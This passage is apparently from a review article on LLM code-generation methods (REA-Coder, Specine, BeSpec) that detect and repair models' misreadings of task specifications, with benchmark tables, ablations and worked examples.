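The model compares each recovered phrase with the hidden one. Differences become new questions, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. REA-Coder never shows the model which public tests failed or what the program returned, and uses the tests only to decide when to stop.

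In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a program had to output the number of chemical bonds between atoms 1 and 2, then between 2 and 3, then between 3 and 1. After the questions, the model had the main logic right but still swapped the last two numbers. For a correct output of 1, 3, 2, its program would have returned 1, 2, 3. Recovering the hidden phrases from the code exposed the wrong order, and the next program was correct.

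This case shows why checking the code can be worthwhile even after the model has answered questions about the task. But the swap doesn't prove that the model misread the order, because the model may have understood it and then made a mistake in the code.

### What REA-Coder achieved

Li and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks: APPS, xCodeEval, LiveCodeBench and two versions of CodeContests, which use the same 165 problems but different numbers of hidden tests. REA-Coder had the highest Pass@1 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the average Pass@1 over the five benchmarks, in per cent. The reasoning column gives the score for the better of two prompts that make the model reason before it writes code, and the "best other method" column uses the strongest competitor on each benchmark.

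| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt | First program after questions | Best other method | Full REA-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 14.9 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.6 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.9 | 55.8 | 65.0 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0 | 68.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.7 |

The first programs that models wrote after questioning were much better than those they wrote from a plain prompt. Qwen3-Coder improved the most, rising from 16.0% to 49.7% on APPS and from 9.7% to 43.0% on xCodeEval. Li and colleagues report these as relative improvements of 210% and 345%, and conclude that methods should correct a model's understanding as early as possible.

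However, much of this gain probably comes from prompting the model to reason before it writes code. The two reasoning prompts alone raised Qwen3-Coder's score on APPS to 37.3% and 44.0%, without any questions or reference answers. The starting score may also be unusually low, since Xu and colleagues got 35.0% on APPS from a plain prompt with the same model. But reasoning can't account for everything, because with GPT-5-mini both reasoning prompts did worse on average than the plain prompt, while questioning did 7 points better.

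The full method's average relative gain over the best other method was 38.13% for Qwen3-Coder, 15.66% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.16% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.39% for GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more because they have more trouble understanding requirements.

Relative gains make this pattern look stronger than it is, because the same improvement is a larger percentage of a low starting score. The weakest model no longer stands out when the gain is measured as the share of the best other method's failures that REA-Coder eliminated. That share was about 16% for Qwen3-Coder, 22% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Gemini 3 Flash.

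Li and colleagues also tested the method with each stage removed in turn. The full method scored 5.82% higher in relative terms (an average of about 3.3 percentage points) than a version without the questioning stage, and 9.99% higher (about 4.8 points) than a version without the phrase-hiding stage. Hiding phrases helped Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than questioning did, but the two stages helped GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash about equally.

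A separate experiment removed one kind of question at a time. Removing questions about the program's purpose lowered the score most, to 55.15%, and removing questions about explanations of the examples lowered it almost as much, to 55.75%. The importance of the examples fits the results for μFiX.

Both reduced versions could still revise the text and try again up to ten times, so the experiment doesn't measure how much repeated attempts contribute. They could matter a lot, since Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording alone fixed nearly as many LiveCodeBench programs as it broke. A system that kept rewording a specification until a program passed the public tests could keep many such lucky successes and discard the failures. However, REA-Coder did better than the other iterative methods when Li and colleagues gave them all the same number of rounds.

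The process is expensive, using roughly 16 to 26 times as many tokens as a plain prompt.

### When the same model is examiner and student

The same model writes REA-Coder's questions, reference answers and answers, so its answers can match the reference answers and still be wrong. Suppose a model consistently reads the k-largest task as requiring descending order. It might write a question about how the program should order the values, with "largest first" as the reference answer, and then give the same answer when it responds as the student. REA-Coder would remove the question as correctly answered. The model might also never write a question about order.

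When the two answers differ, the reference answer may be wrong. REA-Coder would then add an error to the specification while trying to correct the model's understanding. Like sampling many programs, questioning detects disagreement more reliably than error.

μFiX has a firmer basis for its judgement, since the expected output comes from the specification. REA-Coder's hidden phrases have a similar advantage when they come from the user's text. Even a model that always thinks of descending order should notice that "in descending order" and "in the order in which they first appear" mean different things once it sees them side by side. But REA-Coder hides parts of the supplemented specification, so some of the phrases may be the model's own additions.

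The public tests also limit what the second stage can catch. REA-Coder hides phrases only after a program fails. If the only public test were the example with 5, 3, 5, 9, 1, a program that follows reading A or C would pass, and REA-Coder would submit it without comparing the code with the text.

When a model recovers hidden phrases, it sees the text around each gap as well as the code, so it may fill the gap with whatever usually goes there. For example, it might guess "in descending order" after "the k largest distinct values", even if the code preserves list order. Having the model fill the same gaps without the code would show how much of each recovery is guesswork.

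Evidence from models of early 2025 suggests that models are poor judges of their own understanding. *Are They All Good?* tested whether three reasoning models could find faults in written reasoning. On CoderEval, each model working alone found between 0.6% and 8.8% of the faulty cases. When one model defended the reasoning, another challenged it and the third decided, they found between 29% and 44%.

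About 74% of the reasoning was faulty, and a model that called all of it faulty would have found every faulty case. The scoring must have required something more, such as identifying the particular error.

The same study tested whether the models could repair faulty reasoning. When told only that the reasoning had problems, much as in μFiX's correction step, they wrote correct code for 1.7% to 5.2% of the CoderEval cases. A detailed description of the errors raised this to only 3.9% to 7.4%.

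### Understanding a task and solving it

A model can pass a check of its understanding and still write a program that fails. *Are They All Good?* puts the chance of faulty code after correct reasoning at 18.5%, but its own table shows 56 failures among 241 cases of correct reasoning, or about 23%. The rate varied widely between the two benchmarks, from 12 of 182 cases on CoderEval, where each task was to write a single function, to 44 of 59 on the SWE-bench feature requests, which can require coordinated changes across several files.

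Conversely, 25 of the 210 programs that passed their tests followed reasoning that the annotators judged faulty. A wrong answer about a task therefore does not guarantee that the code will be wrong.

Programming contests separate understanding from solving more clearly, because a person can understand what a problem requires without knowing an algorithm for it. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had models explain their solution before writing the program. An expert competitor then examined 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 11 problems.

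In 21 of the 22 explanations, the expert found no crucial detail of the problem wrong or missing. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 invented a constraint that ruled out valid solutions. But seven explanations described an algorithm that was wrong or too slow, and none of those led to a program that passed. Of the 15 with a correct algorithm, 12 led to a program that passed.

On these problems, most failures came from errors in solving the problem or writing the program rather than in reading the text. However, one of the "wrong algorithm" cases involved treating a restricted shift as free movement, which sounds like a misreading of the rules. The sample was also small, with one expert and one contest, and the expert rated none of the problems as hard to understand.

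This matters for REA-Coder because its clarifications can help a model both understand a problem and solve it. In Li and colleagues' repeated-subtraction task, a model could have answered every question about the text correctly and still needed the advice to use the Euclidean algorithm.

Another of their cases is harder to classify. The program had to decide whether a square grid with an even number of cells on each side could be cut into two centrally symmetric parts without the cut touching a marked cell. The model mishandled the smallest grid, which has two cells on each side. Li and colleagues attribute the error to a misunderstanding of the symmetry requirement. REA-Coder corrected it by clarifying the smallest case and adding an equivalent condition for the marked cell.

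But the text didn't state that condition, and finding it is most of the work of solving the problem. The cut has to pass through the centre of the square, so it always touches the four cells that meet there. The smallest grid has only those four cells, so the answer is always no. A programmer who understood the symmetry requirement would still have to work this out.

Such hints can have a large effect. Hadhoud and colleagues gave 19 models expert-written explanations of the solutions to 83 contest problems, and average Pass@1 rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. When the models wrote their own explanations first, the average was 23.1%, about the same as with no explanation. An expert explanation could also correct a misreading, but the 22 annotated cases suggest that strong models rarely misread the problems.

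The improvement from REA-Coder therefore doesn't measure how often models misread specifications. A fairer test would give the model only the clarifications that restate the original requirements, leaving out those that add a derived condition or recommend an algorithm. If the programs still improved by as much, the case for misreading would be considerably stronger.

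## Reconstructing the model's reading from its code

A model's program is evidence of how the model read the task. Someone who has never seen the specification can study the program and write down what it does. Any difference between that description and the specification may point to a requirement that the model misread. Researchers call this lifting, a term they took from tools that turn machine code back into a more readable form.

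The fullest lifting method is Specine, which Tian and Chen presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. (μFiX's code summary was a forerunner.)

### How Specine works

Specine divides the work among four agents, each of them a language model with its own prompt:

1. The coder writes a program from the specification.
2. The tester sees the specification but not the program. It writes tests with ordinary, extreme and large inputs, and predicts the correct output for each.
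3. Specine runs the program on these tests and on any public ones. If the program passes them all, Specine submits it. A single failure counts as a sign of misreading and starts the remaining steps.
4. The lifter sees only the program and describes the task in seven fixed fields.
5. The aligner compares this description with the specification, chooses one or more of ten rules, and adds text to the specification as those rules direct.
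6. The coder writes a new program from the longer specification. Specine keeps the addition if the new program passes more of the public tests, or if it ties on those and passes more of the tester's.

The process runs for up to ten rounds, and Specine submits the program with the best test results.

Suppose the coder follows reading B of the k-largest task and returns the values in descending order:

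```python
def k_largest(values, k):
    distinct = sorted(set(values), reverse=True)
    return distinct[:k] if len(distinct) >= k else []
```

With the list 4, 9, 4, 7, 9, 2 and k = 3, the program returns 9, 7, 4, and the correct output is 4, 9, 7. If the tester has written this test correctly, the program fails and the lifter goes to work. Its description might look like this:

| Field | Possible description |
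|---|---|
| Problem background | Selecting the top values from a list |
| Functional requirements | Find the k largest distinct values |
| Input requirements | A list of comparable values and a whole number k |
| Output requirements | The values in descending order, or an empty list if there are fewer than k |
| Test case examples | None in the code |
| External APIs | None |
| Additional explanation | Repeated values count once |

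The aligner can now compare "in descending order" with "in the order in which they first appear". It might add a sentence such as "List the values in the order of the input, not by size." The lifter never receives the specification, so it can't copy the right answer from it. This is an advantage over REA-Coder's hidden phrases, which the model recovers using the surrounding text.

Tian and Chen added the lifting step because code and requirements are hard to compare directly. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) supports this, reporting that models systematically misjudge whether code meets requirements written in ordinary language. Lifting replaces that comparison with one between two texts, but it adds another step that can go wrong.

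The ten rules come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a program should do.

| Rule | What the aligner adds |
|---|---|
| Background | Context or specialist knowledge |
| Purpose | The main goal of the task |
| Key concepts | Explanations of important terms |
| Input requirements | Types, formats and limits of the input |
| Output requirements | Format, precision or order of the output |
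| Examples with explanations | The steps from each example's input to its output |
| Edge cases | Three more test cases, written by the model |
| APIs | Useful library functions |
| Error handling | What to do with invalid input |
| Hints | Suggested algorithms or data structures |

Some of these rules restate or explain what the user wrote, while others add new material. The hints rule, like some of REA-Coder's clarifications, can help a model solve a task it already understands.

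### Two cases

In one contest problem, GPT-4o-mini missed that the program had to handle two types of query. Tian and Chen first tried PairCoder, in which one agent proposes plans and another writes and repairs the code, but the error remained. It also remained when they told the model to correct the specification, and when the model wrote ten new specifications from the lifted description without the ten rules. When the aligner used both the description and the rules, it clarified the purpose of the two query types, and the model then wrote a correct program.

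The second case shows Specine's progress over several rounds. Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on a CodeContests problem, and Tian and Chen tracked how many private tests each version of its code passed.

| Stage | Private tests passed |
|---|---|
| Original specification | 0% |
| Purpose added | 77.56% |
| Input requirements added | 80.00% |
| Hints added, by the sixth round | 100% |

Specine discarded the additions it tried between the last two stages because they brought no improvement.

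The jump from 0% to 77.56% fits a misreading well, since a clearer account of the purpose needn't add any information missing from the original. Tian and Chen also interpret the final 100% as a sign that the model now fully perceived the specification. But a program that passes 80% of the private tests still scores zero on Pass@1, so a hint turned this failure into a success, and the model may have needed only a better algorithm. Chance may also have contributed at any stage, because the coder sampled its programs at a temperature of 0.8.

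### Results on older and newer models

Tian and Chen tested Specine with four models from 2024: DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used 765 distinct contest problems from five benchmarks: xCodeEval and two versions each of APPS and CodeContests.

Specine had the highest Pass@1 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average relative gain over PairCoder, the best of the ten other methods, was 29.60%. The average score was 28.2% for Specine and 22.9% for PairCoder. The relative gain is large partly because many scores were very low. With DeepSeek-Coder on the stricter version of CodeContests, Specine solved 13 of 165 problems and PairCoder solved 7, a relative gain of 86%.

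The lead is smaller on newer models. Xu and colleagues compared both methods with their own BeSpec, which scored higher than either. The table gives average Pass@1 in per cent. The first four rows come from the original study and the last three from the later one, which also included LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Plain prompt | PairCoder | Specine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
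| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.6 | 16.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.8 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.2 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.3 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.7 | 64.6 | 63.4 |

Xu and colleagues allowed three rounds, while Tian and Chen had allowed ten. In Tian and Chen's study, going from one round to ten raised Specine's Pass@1 by a relative 48%. But Specine was also ahead of the other agent-based methods there after fewer rounds, so the lower limit probably doesn't explain the whole change.

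Li and colleagues did allow ten rounds, but they left out PairCoder. Apart from their own REA-Coder, Specine had the best average with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by just over 3 points with each. It was slightly behind μFiX with DeepSeek-V3.2 and SpecFix with Qwen3-Coder.

Tian and Chen also counted how often each rule raised the share of tests that the program passed. Explaining the examples helped on 14.48% of problems, clarifying the purpose on 13.54%, and spelling out the output requirements on 11.59%. Every rule helped on more than 5%. The first two results agree with those for REA-Coder, whose performance fell most when its questions about purpose or examples were removed. An improved program could still fail some of the tests.

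### How much of the gain depends on finding the misreading

If Specine works by locating misreadings, it should lose most of its advantage when it can no longer locate them. This prediction can be checked against Tian and Chen's tests of five reduced versions. The table gives Pass@1 (%) for GPT-4o-mini on APPS and for the average of all 20 combinations.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini on APPS | Average |
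|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 33.67 | 16.6 |
| Aligner without the ten rules | 42.67 | 21.7 |
| Rules chosen at random, no aligner | 50.33 | 24.2 |
| No public tests | 51.00 | 24.5 |
| Test failures in place of the lifted description | 52.00 | 25.2 |
| No generated tests | 53.00 | 25.6 |
| Full Specine | 56.33 | 28.2 |

The version with random rules is the most informative because it removes the agent that compares the lifted description with the specification, so Specine chooses a rule without first identifying what the model misread. On APPS, the plain prompt solved 101 of the 300 problems, the random version solved 151 and full Specine solved 169. The random version therefore achieved about three quarters of Specine's gain over the plain prompt. Across all 20 combinations, it achieved about two thirds of the gain and still scored higher on average than PairCoder.

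Misreadings may still have caused many of the original failures. A random choice can select the right rule, and Specine keeps whatever improves the test results. If the random version tried one rule per round, each rule would have a 65% chance of being tried within ten rounds. An explanation of the output format could then correct a misreading that no agent had detected.

But as with REA-Coder, the gain could also come from repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of writing at least one correct program in ten tries, and good tests can be used to identify it. Specine had some very good tests on APPS, because the benchmark gives its examples in prose and Tian and Chen instead used three of each problem's private tests as public ones, excluding them from the scoring. The other methods that used public tests also had these, but a plain prompt did not.

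Repeated attempts can't fully explain the gain, because the version without the ten rules could also try again and did much worse. It scored 7.7 points below the random version on APPS, even though it still had the lifted description and an agent to compare that description with the specification. What the rules add seems to matter more than the comparison that selects them. Some of what they add is advice on algorithms, and no version removed only the hints rule, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better understanding.

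Tian and Chen came closest to testing lifting itself when they gave the aligner messages from failed tests instead of the lifted description. This version scored 3.0 points lower on average than full Specine, which is about a quarter of Specine's total gain over a plain prompt. Lifting therefore seems to give the aligner information that test results don't. However, Tian and Chen didn't try giving the aligner the program itself, which might have worked just as well as the lifted description.

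Because of its extra steps, Specine used about 24 times as many tokens as a plain prompt when run with GPT-4o-mini, but still fewer than any of the other agent-based methods.

### False alarms

Many of the tests that Specine relies on have the wrong expected output, so a correct program fails them. When Tian and Chen checked the tests against reference solutions, average accuracy was between 60.17% and 72.92%, depending on the model and benchmark.

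Suppose a share $a$ of the tests is right and the errors are independent of each other. A correct program then passes all $m$ tests with probability $a^m$. For five tests at 70% accuracy, this is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

Specine would flag the other 83% of correct programs as misreadings. For GPT-4o-mini on APPS, that would be 84 of the 101 problems the model solved with a plain prompt. Even if Specine also flagged all 199 failed programs, about 30% of its flags would be false. Tian and Chen included the testing step partly to avoid this. They warn that changing a specification the model has already understood wastes tokens and can make correct code incorrect.

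Real test errors are not independent. A tester that misunderstands a problem will probably get many of its outputs wrong, and on an easy problem it may get them all right. Suppose the tests are 95% accurate for half the problems and 45% accurate for the other half. The average is still 70%, but the chance that a correct program passes five tests rises to about 40%. In the easier half, where most of the correct programs would be, the chance is 77%.

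The true rate of false alarms is therefore probably well below 83%, but it can't be calculated from accuracy per test alone. The share of officially correct solutions that the generated tests reject would give the rate directly. *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system for generating contest problems and tests, uses this measure.

A false alarm doesn't necessarily lead Specine to discard a correct program, because it replaces a program only with one that does better on the tests. The danger is greatest when the tester has misread the task. Suppose the k-largest specification comes with one public test, the list 8, 5, 3 with k = 2, which the correct reading and reading B both pass. If the tester follows reading B, its own tests will require descending order. A correct program would fail many of them, and Specine would replace it as soon as the coder wrote a program that sorted the values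 that way. If the coder shared the tester's misreading, Specine might never start lifting.

Tian and Chen reply that as long as more than half of the tests are right, correct programs will tend to pass more of them, much as in a majority vote. The tests did help overall, and Specine scored 2.6 points lower on average without them. But the majority has to be right on each problem separately, and when the tester has misread a problem, most of its tests for that problem may be wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, argue that tests are effective because they are grounded in the specification. That is a good reason to have the tester work from the text alone, but its tests can be no better than its reading of that text.

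Tian and Chen also examined 60 of Specine's failures by hand. They blamed 23 on poor generated tests, 25 on the aligner applying the rules incorrectly, and 12 on an inaccurate lifted description. That accounts for all 60, so they attributed none to a model that understood the problem but couldn't solve it. It would be surprising if small models never failed that way on contest problems. When Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert examine explanations from much stronger models, most of the failures came from solving the problem or writing the program. The audit is therefore more useful for finding which parts of Specine need work than for explaining why the programs were wrong.

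### Bugs that look like intentions

Even an accurate lifted description records what the program does, which may differ from how the model understood the task. Suppose a model understands the k-largest task but writes `[:k-1]` instead of `[:k]` by mistake. The lifter would report that the task is to return the k − 1 largest values. The aligner would take this for a misread quantity and might add a sentence explaining what k means. The coder would then write a new program, probably without the mistake, and Specine would keep the sentence because the test results had improved. The case would look like a corrected misreading even though the model had understood the task from the start.

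The lifter can also make the opposite mistake and describe what the code was meant to do, since names and comments in a program reveal its purpose. If the code keeps the original order according to a comment, but the next line sorts the values, a careless lifter may repeat the comment. Its description then won't show that the code conflicts with the specification.

Models overlook such faults when they read code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases where models had judged a wrong program correct. In 37% of them, the model had failed to notice wrong behaviour, such as a missing null check that the description had explicitly requested. Describing a task precisely is also difficult. Chen (2026), in *CodeSpecBench*, tested 15 models and found that writing executable specifications was substantially harder for them than writing code.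 Specine's lifter has an easier task because it writes ordinary prose, but prose leaves more room for vagueness.

Tian and Chen judge lifting mainly by the score of the final program, which is weak evidence of whether the descriptions were faithful to the model's reading. Planting errors would be a better test. Researchers could take programs that correctly implement slightly altered specifications, remove the comments and any names that hint at the alteration, and measure how often the lifter recovers it. They could also add ordinary bugs to correct programs and count how many the lifter reports as requirements.

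## Checking predicted behaviours clause by clause

Specine starts from a failed test, which shows that a program gave a wrong answer but not which clause it broke. This limitation matters most when the answer is short. If a program prints NO instead of YES, the model may have misread a boundary case, the numbering of positions or the treatment of repeated values.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, measured how much a more specific message helps. Before any repair, Pass@1 on hard LiveCodeBench problems was 28.1%. It rose to 32.0% when models had one attempt to repair their code and saw the failed input, the expected output and the actual output, and to 36.2% when the researchers described the same failure as a breach of a general rule. The rule is extra text, though, and could help a model solve the problem as well as understand it.

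BeSpec, which Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, looks for this kind of information before any answers are available. A model predicts many small facts about how a correct program should behave, each based on one clause, and BeSpec checks these predictions against the behaviour of a set of programs.

### Predicting a property instead of the answer

A check on one clause can be much simpler than a full test. The table shows three possible checks for the k-largest task.

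| Clause | Check | Input | Output that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "distinct" | No value occurs twice | 9, 9, 5, 3 with k = 2 | 9, 9 (reading A) |
| "in the order in which they first appear" | No value comes before one that appears earlier in the input | 4, 9, 4, 7, 9, 2 with k = 3 | 9, 7, 4 (reading B) |
| "return an empty list" | With fewer than k distinct values, the output is empty | 4, 4 with k = 2 | 4 (reading C) |

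Each of these outputs fails the check in its own row and passes the other two, so the failed check shows which clause was misread. None of the checks requires finding the k largest values.

Models are poor at predicting a program's complete output. *Nexus* (2025) traced 79.7% of the faults in GPT-4.1-nano's tests on LiveCodeBench, and 88.9% on HumanEval, to the expected output, and the rest to the input. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared the outputs predicted by two small Qwen models with those of programs known to be acceptable. On inputs where all the acceptable programs agreed, the models were right 44% and 59% of the time on one set of tasks, and 28% and 50% on another.

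Writing properties seems to be easier for models than writing correct programs. In a study by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63 of 100 LiveCodeBench problems, but for 87 it wrote a valid property that told correct programs from incorrect ones. On the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 and wrote a valid property for 26. Discarding properties that contradicted the public tests raised the number of problems with a valid property from 87 to 93.

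Chen's CodeSpecBench required models to write a complete set of checks, one that accepted every valid input and output and rejected every invalid one. GPT-5-mini's checks accepted all the valid cases in 82.0% of the single-function tasks, rejected all the invalid ones in 59.7%, and did both in 47.0%, so they tended to be too loose. This doesn't contradict the result for single properties, because one good check is enough to expose a misreading of the clause it covers, but a program that passes a loose set of checks may still be wrong.

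A check can also share the program's misreading, as a model's own tests can. He et al. argue that properties break this "cycle of self-deception" because a simple rule is less likely to repeat the errors of a complicated program. This is plausible for errors in logic, but their evidence is weaker for misreadings. When DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote both the programs and the properties, Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 64.4% to 76.5%. When two other models wrote the properties instead, it rose to 74.9% and 76.1%. If shared misreadings had been a major obstacle, a different model's properties might have produced a larger gain, although both of the other models were weaker programmers.

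### The erase game

Xu and colleagues explain BeSpec with a problem adapted from CodeContests. The program receives a sequence of whole numbers. It may repeatedly erase the number at position i if that number is not divisible by i + 1. It must print YES if it can erase the whole sequence and NO otherwise. The text doesn't specify what happens to the positions of the remaining numbers after an erasure.

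In the sequence 1, 3, the number 1 is at position 1 and is not divisible by 2, so the program can erase it. Whether it can also erase the 3 depends on the rule for positions.

| After the program erases 1 | Position of 3 | Divisor | Can the program erase 3? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining number moves up | 1 | 2 | Yes | YES |
| The remaining number keeps its original position | 2 | 3 | No | NO |

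The first rule is the intended one. Xu and colleagues say a reader can infer it from the examples or from convention, but the two examples they quote don't distinguish the two rules, because the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 7, 7 both give YES under either one.

### From clauses to checks

BeSpec first has the model restate the task as an exact input and output layout and a numbered list of clauses. Each clause must contain one requirement and belong to one of seven types: input objects, terms the task introduces, conditions, processes (what an operation changes and when it stops), the objective, the output format, and constraints such as limits on the input. For the erase game, the list includes the sequence as an input object, the divisibility rule as a condition, erasing one number as a process, and the decision about the whole sequence as the objective. No clause covers the positions after an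 erasure.

In BeSpec, a clause must not solve the problem or describe an algorithm. If the model obeys this rule, an improvement under BeSpec is somewhat easier to attribute to a better reading of the specification than an improvement under REA-Coder or Specine.

From the clause list, the model predicts behaviours of four types and links each one to the clause that supports it.

| Type | What it describes | In the erase game |
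|---|---|---|
| Gold | An input and output from the examples, if there are any | 1, 2, 3 gives YES |
| Output | The form of the answer, or a property it always has | Each answer is exactly YES or NO |
| Input | The form of the input, or a special kind of input | The first line gives the number of test cases |
| Semantic | What the rules imply for a class of inputs | A sequence with no erasable number gives NO |

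Another semantic behaviour is that a one-number sequence gives YES exactly when the number is odd. The model also predicts that a sequence should give YES if earlier erasures make the rest erasable, which involves the rule about positions.

The model writes each behaviour as a short Python check. A single check examines the answer to one input, while a metamorphic check compares the answers to two related inputs and can find an error even when nobody knows the correct answer to either. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest on a large network. But if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination must leave the shortest distance unchanged, so two different distances reveal a fault.

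A metamorphic check could also separate the two rules in the erase game. A 1 is not divisible by 2 or any larger number, so a 1 added to the front of a sequence can always be erased. If the other numbers then move up, they return to the positions they had before the 1 was added, so adding a 1 to the front of an erasable sequence must leave the answer at YES. A program that never moves the numbers up fails this check, because it gives YES for the sequence 3 and NO for 1, 3.

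Passing such a check proves little by itself. A program that always prints YES would pass this one but fail others, such as the check for sequences with no erasable number.

### From a mismatch to a new clause

BeSpec then generates up to 20 different programs from the clause list and runs them all on the same generated inputs, with no correct outputs to compare against. A behaviour that every program matches needs no further attention. If some programs print YES for the input 1, 3 and others print NO, BeSpec flags the behaviour. Semantic clustering would reveal the same split, but BeSpec also links it to a clause. When programs disagree about something that no behaviour covers, the model writes a new behaviour for it.

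A mismatch can mean that either the programs or the prediction is wrong, so BeSpec next checks whether the original task requires the behaviour. It first looks for a public example that settles the question. If there is none, it relies on agreement among the programs that reproduce every public example. As a last resort, it uses an LLM judge, which is given the original text and the two competing behaviours but not the clause list or the code. BeSpec discards any behaviour that the task doesn't require.

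In a test of He and colleagues' method on LiveCodeBench, adding properties raised Pass@1 by 1.3 points, and removing those that contradicted the public tests raised it by another 3.1. Agreement among programs is a weaker filter than an example. The two quoted examples for the erase game fit both rules, so choosing between the rules would depend on agreement among the programs or on the judge. If most of the programs kept the original positions, their agreement would favour the wrong rule.

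Once BeSpec has confirmed that the programs broke a required behaviour, the model classifies the cause as either a specification defect, meaning a clause that is unclear, missing or wrong, or a coding mistake that no rewording would have prevented. The model revises the specification only if it finds a specification defect, and it changes only the affected clauses. In the erase game, it adds a process clause stating that the remaining numbers get new positions after each erasure. New programs written from the longer list then all output YES for 1, 3.

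The cycle runs up to three times. BeSpec then removes any program that fails a public example, ranks the rest by how many retained behaviours they satisfy, and submits the highest-ranked one.

### What a pure misreading would look like

The erase game is a case of ambiguity more than misreading, because the wording as quoted allows both rules. A model that keeps the original positions has guessed poorly but hasn't contradicted the text.

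Suppose the text had also said to recount the positions of the remaining numbers from 1. A clause list that kept the original positions would then be a misreading, and anyone could see it by comparing the list with the text. If the list stated the rule correctly but the program still used the original positions, that would be an adherence failure. The clause list is therefore a useful record of the model's reading, although BeSpec's diagnosis doesn't distinguish ambiguity from misreading, since the same rewriting repairs both.

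BeSpec might easily miss the misreading, however, because it derives both the programs and the predicted behaviours from the clause list. If the list kept the original positions, all 20 programs and the predicted behaviour would probably give NO for 1, 3. With no mismatch, BeSpec would never call the judge, even though the judge would have been given the original text containing the sentence. A public example giving YES for 1, 3 would expose the error. Predicting the behaviours directly from the user's text would also help, because one bad restatement couldn't then affect both the programs and the predictions.

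### How much BeSpec improves the code

Xu and colleagues compared BeSpec with nine other methods on 877 problems from CodeContests, APPS, xCodeEval and LiveCodeBench. They scored the CodeContests and APPS programs twice, once with the original tests and once with a larger set, which gives six settings. BeSpec had the highest Pass@1 in all six with each of the three models. For each model, the table shows the averages over the six settings for BeSpec and the strongest other method.

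| Model | Strongest other method | Its Pass@1 (%) | BeSpec's Pass@1 (%) | Relative gain | Tokens, other method | Tokens, BeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Specine | 35.6 | 44.0 | 23.6% | 25,400 | 60,300 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Specine | 34.8 | 41.3 | 18.7% | 61,900 | 122,100 |
| GPT-5-mini | PairCoder | 64.6 | 70.6 | 9.3% | 31,000 | 104,700 |

BeSpec's gains varied by model and benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder on the original CodeContests tests, BeSpec scored 42.4% and Specine 27.9%. With GPT-5-mini on the larger set of APPS tests, the two were one point apart, or three problems out of 300. On LiveCodeBench, where the problems date from 2025 and memorised solutions are less likely, BeSpec scored 71.4% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 61.6% for PairCoder.

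Xu and colleagues suggest that BeSpec can partly compensate for a weak model, because its relative gains were largest with the two weaker models. As with REA-Coder, this pattern depends on how the gains are measured. BeSpec eliminated about 13% of the failures left by the strongest competing method with Qwen3-Coder, 10% with GLM-4.7-Flash and 17% with GPT-5-mini. The comparison leaves out REA-Coder, whose code wasn't available at the time.

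BeSpec used 31 to 43 times as many tokens per problem as a plain prompt, but less than half as many as SpecFix. BeSpec averaged 6 to 19 minutes per problem.

### What the behaviours contribute

To test how much the behaviours help, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder write the clause list and then one program from that list, with no behaviours, checks or rewriting. They also tried the full method with smaller pools of programs. The table gives the average Pass@1 over the six settings.

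| Version | Programs per round | Average Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 19.2 |
| Structured reasoning prompt | 1 | 27.7 |
| Clause list without behaviours | 1 | 28.1 |
| BeSpec | 2 | 38.8 |
| BeSpec | 4 | 42.1 |
| BeSpec | 8 | 39.1 |
| BeSpec | 10 | 43.1 |
| Full BeSpec | 20 | 44.0 |

Without the predicted behaviours, Pass@1 was 22% to 60% lower in relative terms than with the full method, depending on the setting. Writing out the clauses alone helped about as much as asking for structured reasoning before the code.

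But the version without behaviours also lost the pool of programs, the chance to try again and the check against public examples, so the score with two programs per round is more informative. That version averaged just under two rounds, so it had few programs to choose from, but it still scored 3 points more than Specine. Something besides a large pool must be helping, though the public examples could account for part of the gain.

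The table also suggests how much scores vary by chance. Using eight programs per round should work at least as well as using four, yet it scored 3 points lower. BeSpec's lead of 6 to 8 points over the strongest other method is larger than this, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between methods may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also compared BeSpec with two simple voting methods that leave the specification unchanged. They took 40 problems per model and sampled 20 programs for each problem. One method picked a program from the largest group with matching outputs, and the other picked the program that agreed most often with the majority. The table shows how far each method's Pass@1 fell below BeSpec's, in relative terms.

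| Model | Largest group | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25.6% | 24.6% |
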